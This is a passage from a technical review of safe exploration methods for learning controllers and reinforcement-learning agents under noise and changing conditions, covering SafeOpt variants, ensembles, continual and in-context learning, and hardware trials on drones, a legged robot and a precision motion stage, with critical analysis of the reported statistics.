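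The price is that repeated flights no longer average the noise out. The multiplier becomes

$$\beta_t = B + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda}}\;\sqrt{\bar\epsilon_1^2 + \dots + \bar\epsilon_t^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the noise variance in the Gaussian process and $\lambda_{\max}$ is a factor just below 1. Suppose the drone flies one set of gains $n$ times and the noise limit is $\bar\epsilon$ each time. The square root of the sum is $\bar\epsilon\sqrt{n}$, while the uncertainty $\sigma$ at those gains falls as $\sqrt{\lambda/n}$. Their product is $\bar\epsilon$, however large $n$ is. The interval therefore extends by at least about the full noise limit on each side, even after a thousand flights. With the usual formula it would keep shrinking. The drone will struggle to certify gains whose safety margin is smaller than the worst noise it expects from one flight.

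Tokmak and colleagues compared their method with a standard safe algorithm on noise that was uneven and heavy-tailed. At setting $a$, the noise was $|a|/5$ times a draw from the t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Their method stayed safe, while the standard one tested unsafe settings. However, they set the standard method's assumed noise level, $R$, to 0.00001. At $a = 1$ the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.22, some 22,000 times larger. An algorithm that assumes its readings are almost perfect would probably fail with bell-shaped noise of that size too, so the comparison shows the harm of understating noise at least as much as the harm of heavy tails. A fairer test would give the standard method an $R$ that matched the noise at the noisiest setting, and would count violations over many runs instead of illustrating a single example.

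With small, bounded noise and a correct $R$, the two methods did about equally well. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 tests without a violation, but the assumed noise was bell-shaped and equal at all settings, so this result doesn't show how the method handles noise with heavier tails. All the experiments assumed an RKHS norm of 1, so the method still relies on an assumption about smoothness, although it removes one about noise.

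### Penalising variable outcomes

These methods use the noise to judge how well the agent knows a setting's average performance. But variable performance can be harmful in itself. Suppose the drone crashes on any flight that scores below 5. One set of gains scores 10 on average with a standard deviation of 3, and another scores 9 with a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the first set crashes on 4.8% of flights and the second on 0.003%. SafeOpt would choose the first once it knew both averages well, because its safety condition concerns only the average.

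Risk-averse optimisation subtracts a penalty for variance. It looks for the setting with the highest

$$J(x) - \alpha\, s^2(x),$$

where $s^2(x)$ is the variance of single outcomes and $\alpha$ is the strength of the aversion. In the example the second set wins if $\alpha$ is above 0.125. Makarova and colleagues developed this approach in 2021 for noise that varies between settings, and König and colleagues combined it with safety constraints for controller tuning in 2023.

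A penalty on variance doesn't limit harm by itself, because a high enough average can outweigh any variance. The agent also has to estimate the variance, which takes repeated flights at the same setting. With bell-shaped noise, the typical error in that estimate is 47% after ten flights and 14% after a hundred.

This is harder when the environment changes. If performance falls by 0.1 per flight while the drone repeats one setting 20 times, the drift adds 0.33 to the measured variance. The agent would mistake the effect of a draining battery for noise. It would then be more cautious about those gains, but for the wrong reason, and it would fail to predict that the next flight will be worse than the last.

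### Simple functions in a fixed world

The failure rates in these tests depend heavily on how the researchers generated the functions. Fiedler and colleagues used two methods, and the valid version of SafeOpt found worse settings on functions from the method that produced bumpier shapes. A rate such as 3.95% therefore shows that fixed multipliers can fail, but not how often they would fail on a drone.

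Most of the violation counts also come from functions of one variable. SafeOpt needs a grid of settings, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impractical beyond about three dimensions. They adapted LoSBO to work without a grid and tested it in two, six and ten dimensions, but compared it only with random search. A slope limit is much less useful in ten dimensions than in one. If a reading shows that every setting within 0.25 of it is safe, it covers up to half of a range of length 1, but only about 2 parts in a million of a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

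The function stayed fixed during each run in all of these tests except the TVSafeOpt simulations, where noise was tiny. Even in the landing task, the wind was built into the altered simulator before tuning began. If the function changed during a run, LoSBO would keep using settings that had become unsafe, as SafeOpt does. Norm estimation might fail differently, because change can look like roughness. Suppose the drone flies with two sets of gains a tenth of a length scale apart, and a rise in the wind between the flights moves the result from 0.5 to −0.5. A fixed function that passes through both readings needs a norm of at least 10, so the estimate would jump and exploration would probably stop.

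The conformal guarantee should hold up better. Its accounting does not assume that the function is fixed, so it would also limit violations if the function drifted, as long as the starting settings stay safe and the noise stays within its known limits. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on a changing function.

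## Experiments with learning agents in simulation

SafeOpt and similar methods tune a few numbers in a controller that someone else designed. An agent that learns to run or drive from scratch usually has a policy made of a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights, and nobody can write down which values of those weights are safe. Researchers test such agents in simulators, where a robot can fall over a million times and use up nothing but computing time. They can also remove a robot's leg or double the traffic halfway through a run, so these experiments cover change much better than the tests on fixed functions did, though they cover noise less well.

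### Two uncertainties from one set of networks

An ordinary network predicts the future reward of each action as a single number, with no sign of how reliable it is. A common remedy is an ensemble, a group of $K$ networks that learn the same task independently. Network $k$ predicts an average outcome $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$. With $\bar\mu$ as the average of all the $\mu_k$, the two uncertainties are

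$$u_{\text{aleatoric}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2, \qquad u_{\text{epistemic}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^2.$$

This is the law of total variance again, with the networks representing the possible values of $\theta$. Suppose five networks predict scores of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 for a manoeuvre, each with a variance of 1. The epistemic part of the total variance is 2 and the aleatoric part is 1. If all five predicted 10 with a variance of 3, the total would still be 3, but it would all be aleatoric, so practising the manoeuvre would not reduce it.

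The epistemic estimate is useful only if the networks disagree where they lack data, and they might not. Charpentier and colleagues tested this in 2022 on three small tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum and landing a spacecraft. They compared ensembles with three other estimators. Dropout switches off random parts of a single network on each pass. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process on top of a network. An evidential network estimates how much of its training data resembled the present state.

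A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains and rise in unfamiliar states. Only the evidential network's estimate did both. The ensemble and dropout estimates rose during training or never settled, and both were poor at recognising states that the researchers had replaced with pure noise. An agent that relies on disagreement within an ensemble to warn it may therefore get no warning in conditions it has never met. The tasks were small and there were only five runs per method, so I wouldn't rule out every ensemble on this evidence.

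After training, Charpentier and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to the sensor readings, the actions or the transitions. Few tests vary the noise level in this way. Deep kernel learning and the evidential network became less confident under most of these disturbances. All four estimators had the most trouble with noise in the actions, which is the kind of disturbance a drone faces when its rotors stop delivering the thrust it commands.

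Agents whose exploration was guided by epistemic uncertainty learned faster than agents guided by aleatoric uncertainty. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, they also completed fewer episodes, which is the closest the study comes to a safety result, because each completed episode meant a failure and a restart.

Another way to capture aleatoric uncertainty is to learn the whole distribution of returns, where the return $Z$ is the total discounted reward from now on. The network adjusts its predictions until

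$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} r(s,a) + \gamma Z(s',a'),$$

which means that the two sides have the same distribution. Suppose a fast turn earns 10 on 95% of attempts but ends in a crash worth −50 on the rest, while a gentle turn always earns 7. Both average 7, so a network that predicts only averages cannot tell them apart. A return distribution shows the crash.

Malekzadeh and colleagues object to agents that seek out the largest sum of the two uncertainties, because noise soon dominates that sum as the agent practises. After 100 attempts each, a gusty manoeuvre with a noise variance of 1 has a sum of 1.01, and a calm one with a noise variance of 0.1 has a sum of 0.101, so the agent keeps returning to the gusty one. Their own agent treats the parameters of the return distribution as uncertain and chooses the action with the highest $\mathbb{E}[Z] - \mathrm{Var}(Z)$. In the highway simulator and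 two Atari games, it earned more reward than agents guided by either uncertainty alone or by their sum.

### Optimism about learning, pessimism about harm

Subtracting variance makes an agent avoid what it does not understand, but an agent that always does so learns nothing new. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, get round this by using the same uncertainty in opposite ways for exploration and for safety. Let $Q_n$ be the set of models of the dynamics that fit the data after $n$ episodes. The agent chooses its next policy by solving

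$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f \in Q_n} J_n(\pi,f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in Q_n} J_c(\pi,f') \le d,$$

where $J_n$ is the total model uncertainty the agent expects to encounter along the way and $J_c$ is the expected cost. It assumes the most informative plausible world when it looks for something to learn, and the most harmful one when it checks the budget. After a fixed number of episodes it switches from seeking uncertainty to seeking reward, and keeps the same constraint.

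Suppose five models predict that a policy will lead to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3 minutes of repairs, and the limit is 1 minute. The average, 0.56, is within the limit, but the agent rejects the policy because the last prediction exceeds it. The agent can still fly a gentler version, and if the new data bring the five predictions closer together, it may be able to use the original policy.

The theorem for ActSafe guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within budget in every episode, which is stronger than the usual bounds on total violations in a CMDP. It assumes fixed dynamics with a known limit on their RKHS norm, independent Gaussian noise, a known cost function and a starting set of safe policies. A bound on the number of episodes needed to find a nearly optimal policy contains a factor of $T^6$, where $T$ is the number of steps per episode. Like many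 CMDP bounds, it is therefore far too large to be useful for long episodes.

In the experiments closest to the theory, which used a Gaussian process as the model, ActSafe learned about a pendulum and a pole on a cart for ten episodes without incurring any cost. The same algorithm without the pessimism broke its limits. However, pessimism also left ActSafe with a lower final reward than the unsafe versions.

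Gaussian processes cannot handle camera images, so As and colleagues used an ensemble for them and approximated the worst case. On a standard set of navigation tasks, over ten runs, ActSafe had far fewer violations than three other safe learning methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In three harder tasks, which gave a reward only for reaching the goal, it beat an agent that pursued reward alone and broke the constraint once.

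But the ensemble starts with random weights, so its first predictions of harm are meaningless. Every agent therefore practiced first for 200,000 steps in which violations did not count. These steps made up less than 5% of the data, and As and colleagues compare them to practice under supervision. A drone receiving 100 commands a second would still fly for 33 minutes with no safety limit.

The pessimism also covers only the possibilities represented in the set of models. If five networks are all trained on flights with a fresh battery, their predictions will converge, and even the most pessimistic network will still model a fresh battery. When the battery fades, nothing in the algorithm makes the predictions diverge again until the data include bad flights.

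### Robots that break and are repaired

A neural network trained on new conditions can lose what it learned about old ones, because the same weights serve both and the new training overwrites them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It matters for safety if an agent forgets how to avoid harm.

Coursey and colleagues built three simulated tasks to test safe learning under changing conditions. In the first, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah earns reward for speed but incurs a cost of 1 at every step above 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps it loses a leg or gets one back, through eight stages. In the second, a four-legged robot called Ant loses its two front or two back legs on the same schedule, with a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second. In the third, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and shuts a drawer, with two million steps for each, then repeats all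 three. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, so if the mug falls over at the start of a 500-step episode and stays down, the total cost can reach 45,000.

The experiments make the problem easier by telling the agents when each change happens and by using soft constraints, so violations count against an agent without ending the episode. Each method had five runs with different random seeds.

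The simplest of their eight methods is PPO, a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps and ignores cost. CPO restricts each update to policies that it expects to meet the constraint. PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID put an adjustable price on cost, as primal-dual methods do. None of these makes any effort to remember. Experience replay does, by mixing old data into each update, and so does elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered before:

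$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the current task, $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ at the end of an earlier task, $F_i$ measures how strongly the policy's choices on that earlier task depended on weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Coursey and colleagues added two variants of their own. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged but lowers $F_i$ where the old behaviour was costly, so that training can more easily overwrite that behaviour.

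The forgetting column gives the drop in reward between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of what the agent had gained by training.

| Method | HalfCheetah: cost | HalfCheetah: forgetting | Ant: cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 0.242 | 9,181 | 0.89 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 496 | 0.588 | 886 | 0.85 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 831 | 0.284 | 1,010 | 0.12 | 55,758 |
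| CPPO-PID | 577 | 0.242 | 801 | 0.01 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 | 0.242 | 11,062 | 0.88 | 130,253 |
| Experience replay | 667 | 0.173 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 0.180 | 312 | 0.14 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 6,294 | 0.221 | 11,209 | 0.79 | 126,259 |

On HalfCheetah, CPO cut PPO's cost by 93% but forgot the most of any method. Safe EWC had the lowest cost and forgot much less, but its lead over CPO in cost is uncertain because the standard deviation (452) is larger than the cost itself. The result is clearer on Ant, where Safe EWC's cost was 312 and the next lowest was 801, with standard deviations below 100. Cost-Fisher EWC was free to forget costly behaviour, but this did not make it safe, since it had about as many violations as ordinary EWC.

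Safe EWC's success with the runners depends on how large the penalty happens to be relative to the reward. HalfCheetah earns about 1 unit of reward per step for each metre per second, and loses 5 for each step above the speed limit. Ignoring the small penalty for effort, speeding would therefore earn more reward than staying at the limit only above about 8.2 metres per second. The same penalty would not deter a robot that could run at 10 metres per second.

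On the arm, the same factor of 5 was far too strong. A fallen mug reduces the reward by 450 units per step, and Safe EWC completed the task in only 14% of attempts, against 89% for PPO. An arm can avoid knocking over the mug by hardly ever reaching for the button. CPPO-PID is the clearest example, with the lowest cost of all and a success rate of 1%. CPO completed the task in 85% of attempts with 39% less cost than PPO, but the costs on the arm varied so much between tasks and runs that even this difference is doubtful.

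### Did the agents forget how to be safe?

The forgetting scores cannot be used to answer this, because they measure lost reward (or lost success, for the arm). On the runners, forgetting can even make a robot look safer, because a robot that has forgotten how to run cannot break a speed limit. Experience replay had a low cost on HalfCheetah largely because it learned so little, with a final reward of 505 against PPO's 2,079.

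The better evidence comes from when the arm changed tasks, since the rule about the mug stayed the same. CPO's cost jumped when it switched from the tap to the button. It jumped again when CPO returned to the button task, even though it had already spent two million steps learning to press the button without spilling the coffee. This looks like forgetting safe behaviour. Safe EWC showed no such jump, but it rarely completed the task either, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether it remembered how to act safely.

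All the methods tended to have more violations just after a change, even with advance knowledge of when it would happen. A real drone would also have to detect the change first. EWC is also harder to apply to gradual change, such as a battery draining smoothly, because there is no clear point at which to store the old weights. Coursey and colleagues suggest that an ordinary safe learning method that keeps adapting may be enough for gradual change, though they did not test this.

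In a side experiment, they moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the training loss, and the cost on HalfCheetah rose from 393 to 6,423. They attribute this to the penalty being too weak relative to the other terms, but it probably had no effect. The reward, forgetting, cost and standard deviations are all identical, to the last digit, to those of EWC with no cost penalty. A recorded cost is a constant with respect to the network's weights, so adding it to the loss does not change how the weights are updated.

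### Constraints that follow the traffic

An agent can also recognise which conditions it is in and behave accordingly, instead of relearning them each time. Chen, Liu and colleagues took this approach in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments* (2021). They used meta-learning, training on many variants of an environment so that the agent can adapt quickly to a new one. Their model infers the current variant from recent transitions. Before acting, the agent samples possible futures from the model, taking the model's uncertainty into account, and checks them against the safety constraints.

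That method adapts the agent's predictions to the context but keeps the constraints fixed. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) argues that the constraints should adapt too. For example, a gap of ten metres may be enough in light traffic but too little among aggressive drivers, even though the aim of avoiding collisions stays the same.

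The resulting system, LILAC+, drives a simulated car that has to merge onto a motorway. The context has three parts: how dense the traffic is, how aggressively the other cars drive and how noisy the sensors are. A forecaster counts how often each context has followed each other one and predicts the most likely sequence, with a bias towards no change. LILAC+ then sets minimum gaps, times to collision and closing speeds for the present and predicted contexts. It also spreads what is left of a safety budget over the rest of the drive. The cost allowed at the next step is

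$$\tau_t = \frac{B_t}{N_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha R_t+\beta\max(0,\rho_t-1)},$$

where $B_t$ is the remaining budget, $N_t$ is the number of steps left, $R_t$ is the predicted risk, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that the designer chooses, and $\rho_t$ compares the speed of change with the agent's ability to adapt. With 10 units left for 100 steps, the basic allowance is 0.1 per step. If the risk term and the adaptation term each come to 1, the allowance falls to 0.033. When the policy proposes an action that breaks any of the limits, LILAC+ replaces it with a permitted one or uses a fallback action.

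The main test used strong changes in context, with 30 runs from 10 random seeds.

| Constraints | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive (LILAC+) | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints accounted for 98% of the total reduction in violations. Switching to adaptive constraints removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations, which could matter a great deal if the violations are crashes. Fixed constraints reduced reward by about 0.4 units for each violation they prevented, while the switch to adaptive constraints reduced it by about 3 units for each additional violation prevented.

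Tomashevskiy doesn't report whether a stricter set of fixed constraints could have done the same, but there is a hint that it couldn't. LILAC+ had fewer violations than the fixed constraints even though it scored about 5% lower on clearance, a measure of the safety buffer it kept. It seems to have kept a larger buffer only when it needed one.

A larger limitation is that the detector read the context directly from the simulator. LILAC+ received the density and aggressiveness of the traffic and the noise level of its own sensors with no delay. A real car would have to estimate these from the same noisy sensors, and its estimates would be late and sometimes wrong. The results are therefore closer to an upper limit on what adaptive constraints could achieve than to a forecast of their performance on a road.

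LILAC+'s violation count averages 1.55, with a standard deviation of only 0.01 between runs. Whole-number counts with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.5, so each run's figure is presumably an average over many drives. The small spread is therefore no reason for confidence about how a single drive will go.

### When the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt

In a January 2026 survey, Tomashevskiy pointed out that how fast an agent adapts affects safety as well as performance, because a car whose control system adjusts too slowly to unfamiliar conditions can crash before it has learned anything. LILAC+ later expressed this idea as a ratio, $\rho_t$, which divides the predicted change in context per step by the largest recent change from which the car recovered without using its fallback. When the ratio is above 1, conditions may be about to change faster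 than the agent can follow, so the agent becomes more cautious in advance.

A follow-up from July 2026, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, removes the main weakness of the LILAC+ test. Its agent has to infer the context from a window of recent transitions. A network compresses that window into a point $\hat\kappa_t$, and a second network forecasts where the point will be ten updates later. The ratio becomes

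$$\rho_t = \frac{\lVert\hat\kappa_{t+10}-\hat\kappa_t\rVert}{C_{\text{adapt}}},$$

where $C_{\text{adapt}}$ comes from practice runs. Tomashevskiy collects the shifts after which the agent returned to a low rate of violations within a set time, and takes a chosen quantile of their sizes. If $C_{\text{adapt}}$ is 2 and the forecast shift is 3, the ratio is 1.5 and the agent tightens its limits.

This threshold can be too generous because it is calculated without the failures. Suppose the agent has met 100 shifts of size 3 and recovered from 20 of them. The calculation includes those 20 as evidence that the agent can handle shifts of that size but leaves out the other 80.

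The agent can use the ratio to penalise risky actions during learning, to block them with a shield when it chooses an action, or both. The table shows the share of steps with a violation, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after | Worst stretch of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the ratio | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
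| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Every version had fewer violations than the ordinary agent. But for two of the four methods, the reported violation rate is lower in the worst stretch of 1,000 steps in a run than in the average stretch of 1,000 steps after a switch, which is impossible by definition. Either the calculation differed from the definitions in the paper or the table contains an error, so I wouldn't rely on comparisons between the columns.

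The pace of change in this test is also extreme. At every step there was a 50% chance that the traffic would switch to another regime, so a regime lasted two steps on average, and the "first 1,000 steps after a switch" contained about 500 further switches. That explains why the ordinary agent did equally badly early and late. It also makes change hard to distinguish from noise. The agent can predict very little about which regime will be in force ten updates ahead, and it might do as well to treat the regimes as randomness in outcomes. Tomashevskiy also tried slower switching, down to once in 100 steps on average. The full method had a lower rate of early violations than the ordinary agent at every speed, though the gap varied irregularly.

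Both of these driving tests change traffic and sensor noise together from one regime to the next, so they cannot show whether denser traffic, poorer sensors or the combination caused the violations, or which of them the adaptive constraints helped with. The follow-up also gives no figures for how well the car performed its task. This omission matters because, in the LILAC+ test, reward was 38% lower for the fully adaptive agent than for the unconstrained one.

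### Learning from the record without changing the weights

An agent that uses in-context reinforcement learning cannot forget in the way that CPO did, because its weights do not change after training. Its network trains on many tasks in advance. In use, the network's input includes the full record of the agent's recent states, actions, rewards and costs, which lets it adapt as the record grows.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added a safety budget to this method. Their agent, SCARED, has to maximise total reward over $K$ episodes on a task it has never seen, with an expected cost of at most $\delta$ in each episode. During the advance training, the penalty counts only episodes that exceed the budget,

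$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\right]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)]-\delta\Big]^+,$$

where $G$ and $G_c$ are the total reward and cost of episode $\tau_k$. The price $\lambda$ responds to the worst episode. A cautious episode therefore cannot pay for a reckless one, which is the kind of offsetting that many CMDP bounds allow. Moeini and colleagues prove that the policies at which this procedure comes to rest are the best ones that satisfy the constraint. The proof concerns the training objective, and it does not guarantee that the network will stay within budget on an unfamiliar task.

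The simplest test is a 9-by-9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles and a hidden goal. The agent sees only its own position and finds an obstacle by stepping on it, at a cost of 1. In training, the obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre, where the agent starts. In testing, they were mostly near the edge, so the agent could not succeed by blending solutions it already knew. Other tests used simulated robots with hidden obstacles, and HalfCheetah and Ant with new target speeds.

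In all the environments, SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell from episode to episode. When the researchers gave it a larger budget, it explored more boldly and earned more reward, and nearly all its episodes stayed within the budget they set. Two methods that update their weights during use did not learn to reduce violations. A network trained to imitate the learning histories of an existing safe algorithm also did not learn to reduce them in the harder environments. On Ant, that network's cost rose and its reward fell as the record grew.

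This counts as safe exploration only for harm that the agent can tolerate several times. SCARED has to hit some obstacles to learn where they are. That is acceptable with a budget of 5, but with a budget of 0 the agent has no way to learn where the obstacles are.

The task also stayed the same throughout each test, which is still the usual arrangement. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the remaining budget in each episode, much as LILAC+ does, and again relies on a growing record with fixed weights. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) states that both the task and the weights stay fixed during evaluation.

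The agent's growing record becomes a problem when the environment changes. If someone moves the obstacles after ten episodes, the record still shows the old squares as dangerous and the new ones as safe. The more often the agent crossed one of the new squares without harm, the stronger the misleading evidence is. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* describes how old experience can go stale, mislead the agent and then become useful again if the earlier conditions return. An agent would have to work out which parts of its record still apply, and the survey points out that tests on new but fixed tasks cannot show whether it can. Tests would need to measure how quickly an agent recovers after a shift and how much outdated records harm it.

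## Trials on physical machines and records from systems in use

Unlike a crash in simulation, damage to a physical machine costs money, so most experiments on physical machines tune a few numbers in a controller that already works. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model such as a Gaussian process to choose each test. Only 16 of the studies used safe exploration, and only two dealt with change over time. One of those two used small quadcopters, and the other used a machine of the kind found in chip factories to move loads.

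### Thirty flights in a still room

In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues presented the first use of SafeOpt on a real robot. A Parrot AR.Drone had to move one metre and settle at its new position, and they scored each attempt over five seconds. They supplied starting gains that flew the drone safely but poorly. The algorithm could choose among 10,000 combinations of two gains, including some that the researchers knew would crash the drone. They note that an ordinary optimiser would have started with an unstable combination, because its model's predictions were most uncertain there.

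The drone made 30 test flights. The first few used gains very close to the starting ones, later flights tried a wider range, and the last ones stayed near the best gains found. Performance never fell below the safety limit. That limit was within about 5% of the starting controller's performance, so a flight could have broken it without coming close to crashing.

If the thirty trials were independent repeats of one test, completing them without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 9.5%, with 95% confidence. The trials also took place in nearly ideal conditions. Overhead cameras tracked the drone with little noise, most of the scatter in the scores came from small differences in its starting position, and the researchers changed only the gains between flights. The experiment showed that a cautious search can work on real hardware when the environment does not change.

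### A drone that checks its own predictions

Holzapfel and colleagues added change. Their algorithm, ETSO, runs the version of SafeOpt that Berkenkamp and colleagues used, but compares the score of every flight with the model's prediction. If the model predicts $\mu(a)$ for gains $a$ with uncertainty $\sigma(a)$, and the flight scores $\hat J$, the alarm goes off when

$$|\hat J - \mu(a)| > \sqrt{\rho}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\,\sigma(a) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}\right).$$

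The factor $\rho$ grows slowly with the number of flights since the last reset. In the theory behind the alarm, both terms in the brackets have their full weight, which keeps false alarms rare. Holzapfel and colleagues reduced the weights so that the drone would return to its backup sooner, but as a result the proof about false alarms no longer applies.

After an alarm, the algorithm discards all its data except those from the flight that set the alarm off. It flies the drone once with the backup controller, which uses the gains from the drone's standard firmware, and then starts exploring again from there. It also recalculates the safety limit from the backup's new score, so "safe" means not much worse than the backup under present conditions. If a change makes every controller fly worse, the limit drops too.

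The researchers tuned four gains of the position controller on a Crazyflie, a very small quadcopter. Every test began with a flat figure of eight. In one test the path then changed to an hourglass shape, and in another to a figure of eight with changes in height. In the third, the path stayed the same, but the researchers applied a constant multiplier to the gains of a second controller, which keeps the drone at the right tilt. They point out that this has the same effect as misjudging how strongly the drone resists rotation.

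The hourglass made little difference to performance and did not trigger the alarm, so the drone avoided an unnecessary restart. The changes in height triggered the alarm, and ETSO then found better gains than a version of SafeOpt that had finished searching before the change. The crashes happened in the third test.

| Test of the changed tilt controller | ETSO | SafeOpt, search finished | SafeOpt, still searching |
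|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, gains × 0.65 | No crashes | No crashes | 50 of 50 runs |
| Real drone, gains × 0.40 | No crashes | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The simulated result is hard to explain by luck, but the flights with the real drone are much weaker evidence. If ETSO also had ten runs and all three methods were equally likely to crash, there would be about an 18% chance that all four crashes happened with the other two methods. Ten runs without a crash are also consistent with a crash rate as high as 26%.

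The comparison of flying performance leaves out runs that ended in failure, which, if anything, makes the two versions of SafeOpt look better. Successive flights were also not fully independent, because the gains from one still had some influence on the next even though Holzapfel and colleagues paused between them.

The researchers made the change artificially, in software, at one moment, and left it in place for the rest of the run. The battery limited each run to 20 flights, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure what happens as a battery drains or the wind picks up.

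### An alarm that comes after the flight

ETSO gets one score per flight, only after the flight ends. When conditions change, the drone therefore has to complete at least one flight with gains chosen for the old conditions. The safety proof assumes that the drone survives. It did in the hardware tests, but a stronger change could destroy it before the algorithm has a new score to compare.

The alarm can also miss a change that matters. While searching, the drone tests the gains it is least sure about, and for those gains only a large error sets off the alarm. In the experiments, the backup scores about −1, the noise is 0.016, and the paper's settings put the safety limit at about −1.23. If $\sqrt{\rho}$ is 4, the alarm goes off when the score is wrong by more than about 0.05 for well-tested gains with an uncertainty of 0.01, and by more than about 0.32 for less familiar gains with an uncertainty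 of 0.1.

Suppose the model predicts a score of −1.0 for those less familiar gains. Two standard deviations below that is −1.2, so the gains are in the safe set. Conditions then change, and a flight with these gains scores −1.3. This breaks the limit, but the error of 0.3 is too small to raise an alarm. The new reading will remove these gains from the safe set, but other gains in the set will remain certified by flights in the old conditions.

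Smooth drift makes this worse because the model adjusts to each new reading, so its errors can stay small. In the TVSafeOpt simulations, the same method missed some changes for this reason. A more sensitive alarm would catch more of them, but it would also raise more false alarms, and a battery that lasts 20 flights allows few restarts.

For machines that might not survive the first flight after a change, Holzapfel and colleagues suggest methods that can interrupt a trial while it is running. A team at ETH Zürich had already used such a method on a walking robot.

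### Interrupting a bad step

Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the gains of a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized, four-legged robot. A planner calculates the forces each joint should produce, but friction and motor behaviour make the real legs move differently, and the gains correct the difference. A trial broke the safety limit if the joints ever strayed too far from their planned motion.

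Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of search. In the first, it stays inside the safe set, as SafeOpt does, and records the states the robot passes through along with the gains that were safe there. In the second, it tries gains that have not been certified as safe. At every reading, it checks whether some recorded gains could still bring the robot back from its present state. If not, it switches to the recorded gains with the largest margin.

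For example, suppose some recorded gains have a margin of 0.5, which shrinks by at most 2 for each unit of distance between the recorded state and the current state. Switching to those gains can rescue the robot from up to 0.25 units away. If the robot can move 0.05 units between readings, the algorithm has to switch before the distance passes 0.20. Such robots typically take 500 to 1,000 readings a second, so the algorithm can switch within a couple of milliseconds, whereas ETSO has to wait until the flight ends.

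This also avoids a limit of SafeOpt, which cannot reach good settings beyond a band of unsafe ones. The walking robot can try them because it can abandon the attempt. This requires the further assumption that the recorded gains work from nearby states.

On the real robot, the algorithm tuned a trot and then a crawl, and found good gains within 50 learning steps. The gait served as the context, so data from the trot helped with the crawl. The robot did not break the safety limit in any of the three runs. In simulation, with disturbances at every joint, an optimiser with no safety rule broke the limit in 4.7% of trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl. At 4.7%, 50 trials would produce about two violations.

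The unsafe optimiser was understandably not run on the hardware, so the real robot's clean record has no comparison. On their own, three runs without a violation are consistent with a violation rate of up to 63%.

The changes in context were also relatively mild, because an operator chooses the gait and the algorithm was always given the exact context. The researchers did push the robot and put socks on its feet to make it slip, but only to compare the original gains with the tuned ones. The robot recovered with the tuned gains and tended to fall with the original ones, so tuning made it more robust. These trials don't test whether the recorded gains would rescue a robot that was exploring on a floor that had just become slippery. They might not, since the robot would have recorded them on a floor with better grip.

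Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness bounds their theory requires are generally unknown, and that poorly chosen backup settings can make exploration unsafe or prevent any exploration outside the safe set.

### A load that comes and goes

The other hardware study of changing conditions, *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (König, Krishnadas and colleagues, 2024), concerns a linear axis that carries a load along rails and positions it to within ten micrometres. Too much vibration spoils the work, and controller gains that suit a light load may make a heavy one vibrate. The algorithm took the weight of the load and the length of each movement as context. It tuned four controller parameters and had to keep vibration in the 140 to 1,250 hertz band below a limit.

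In the first experiment the machine made 135 movements of ten millimetres, and the load switched between 0.4 and 2 kilograms every 15 movements. The algorithm needed fewer tests after each successive switch. After three switches it found the best settings almost at once, because it had kept the data from the last time the machine carried that load. ETSO would have discarded those data. A measured context is useful when old conditions return and the agent can recognise them.

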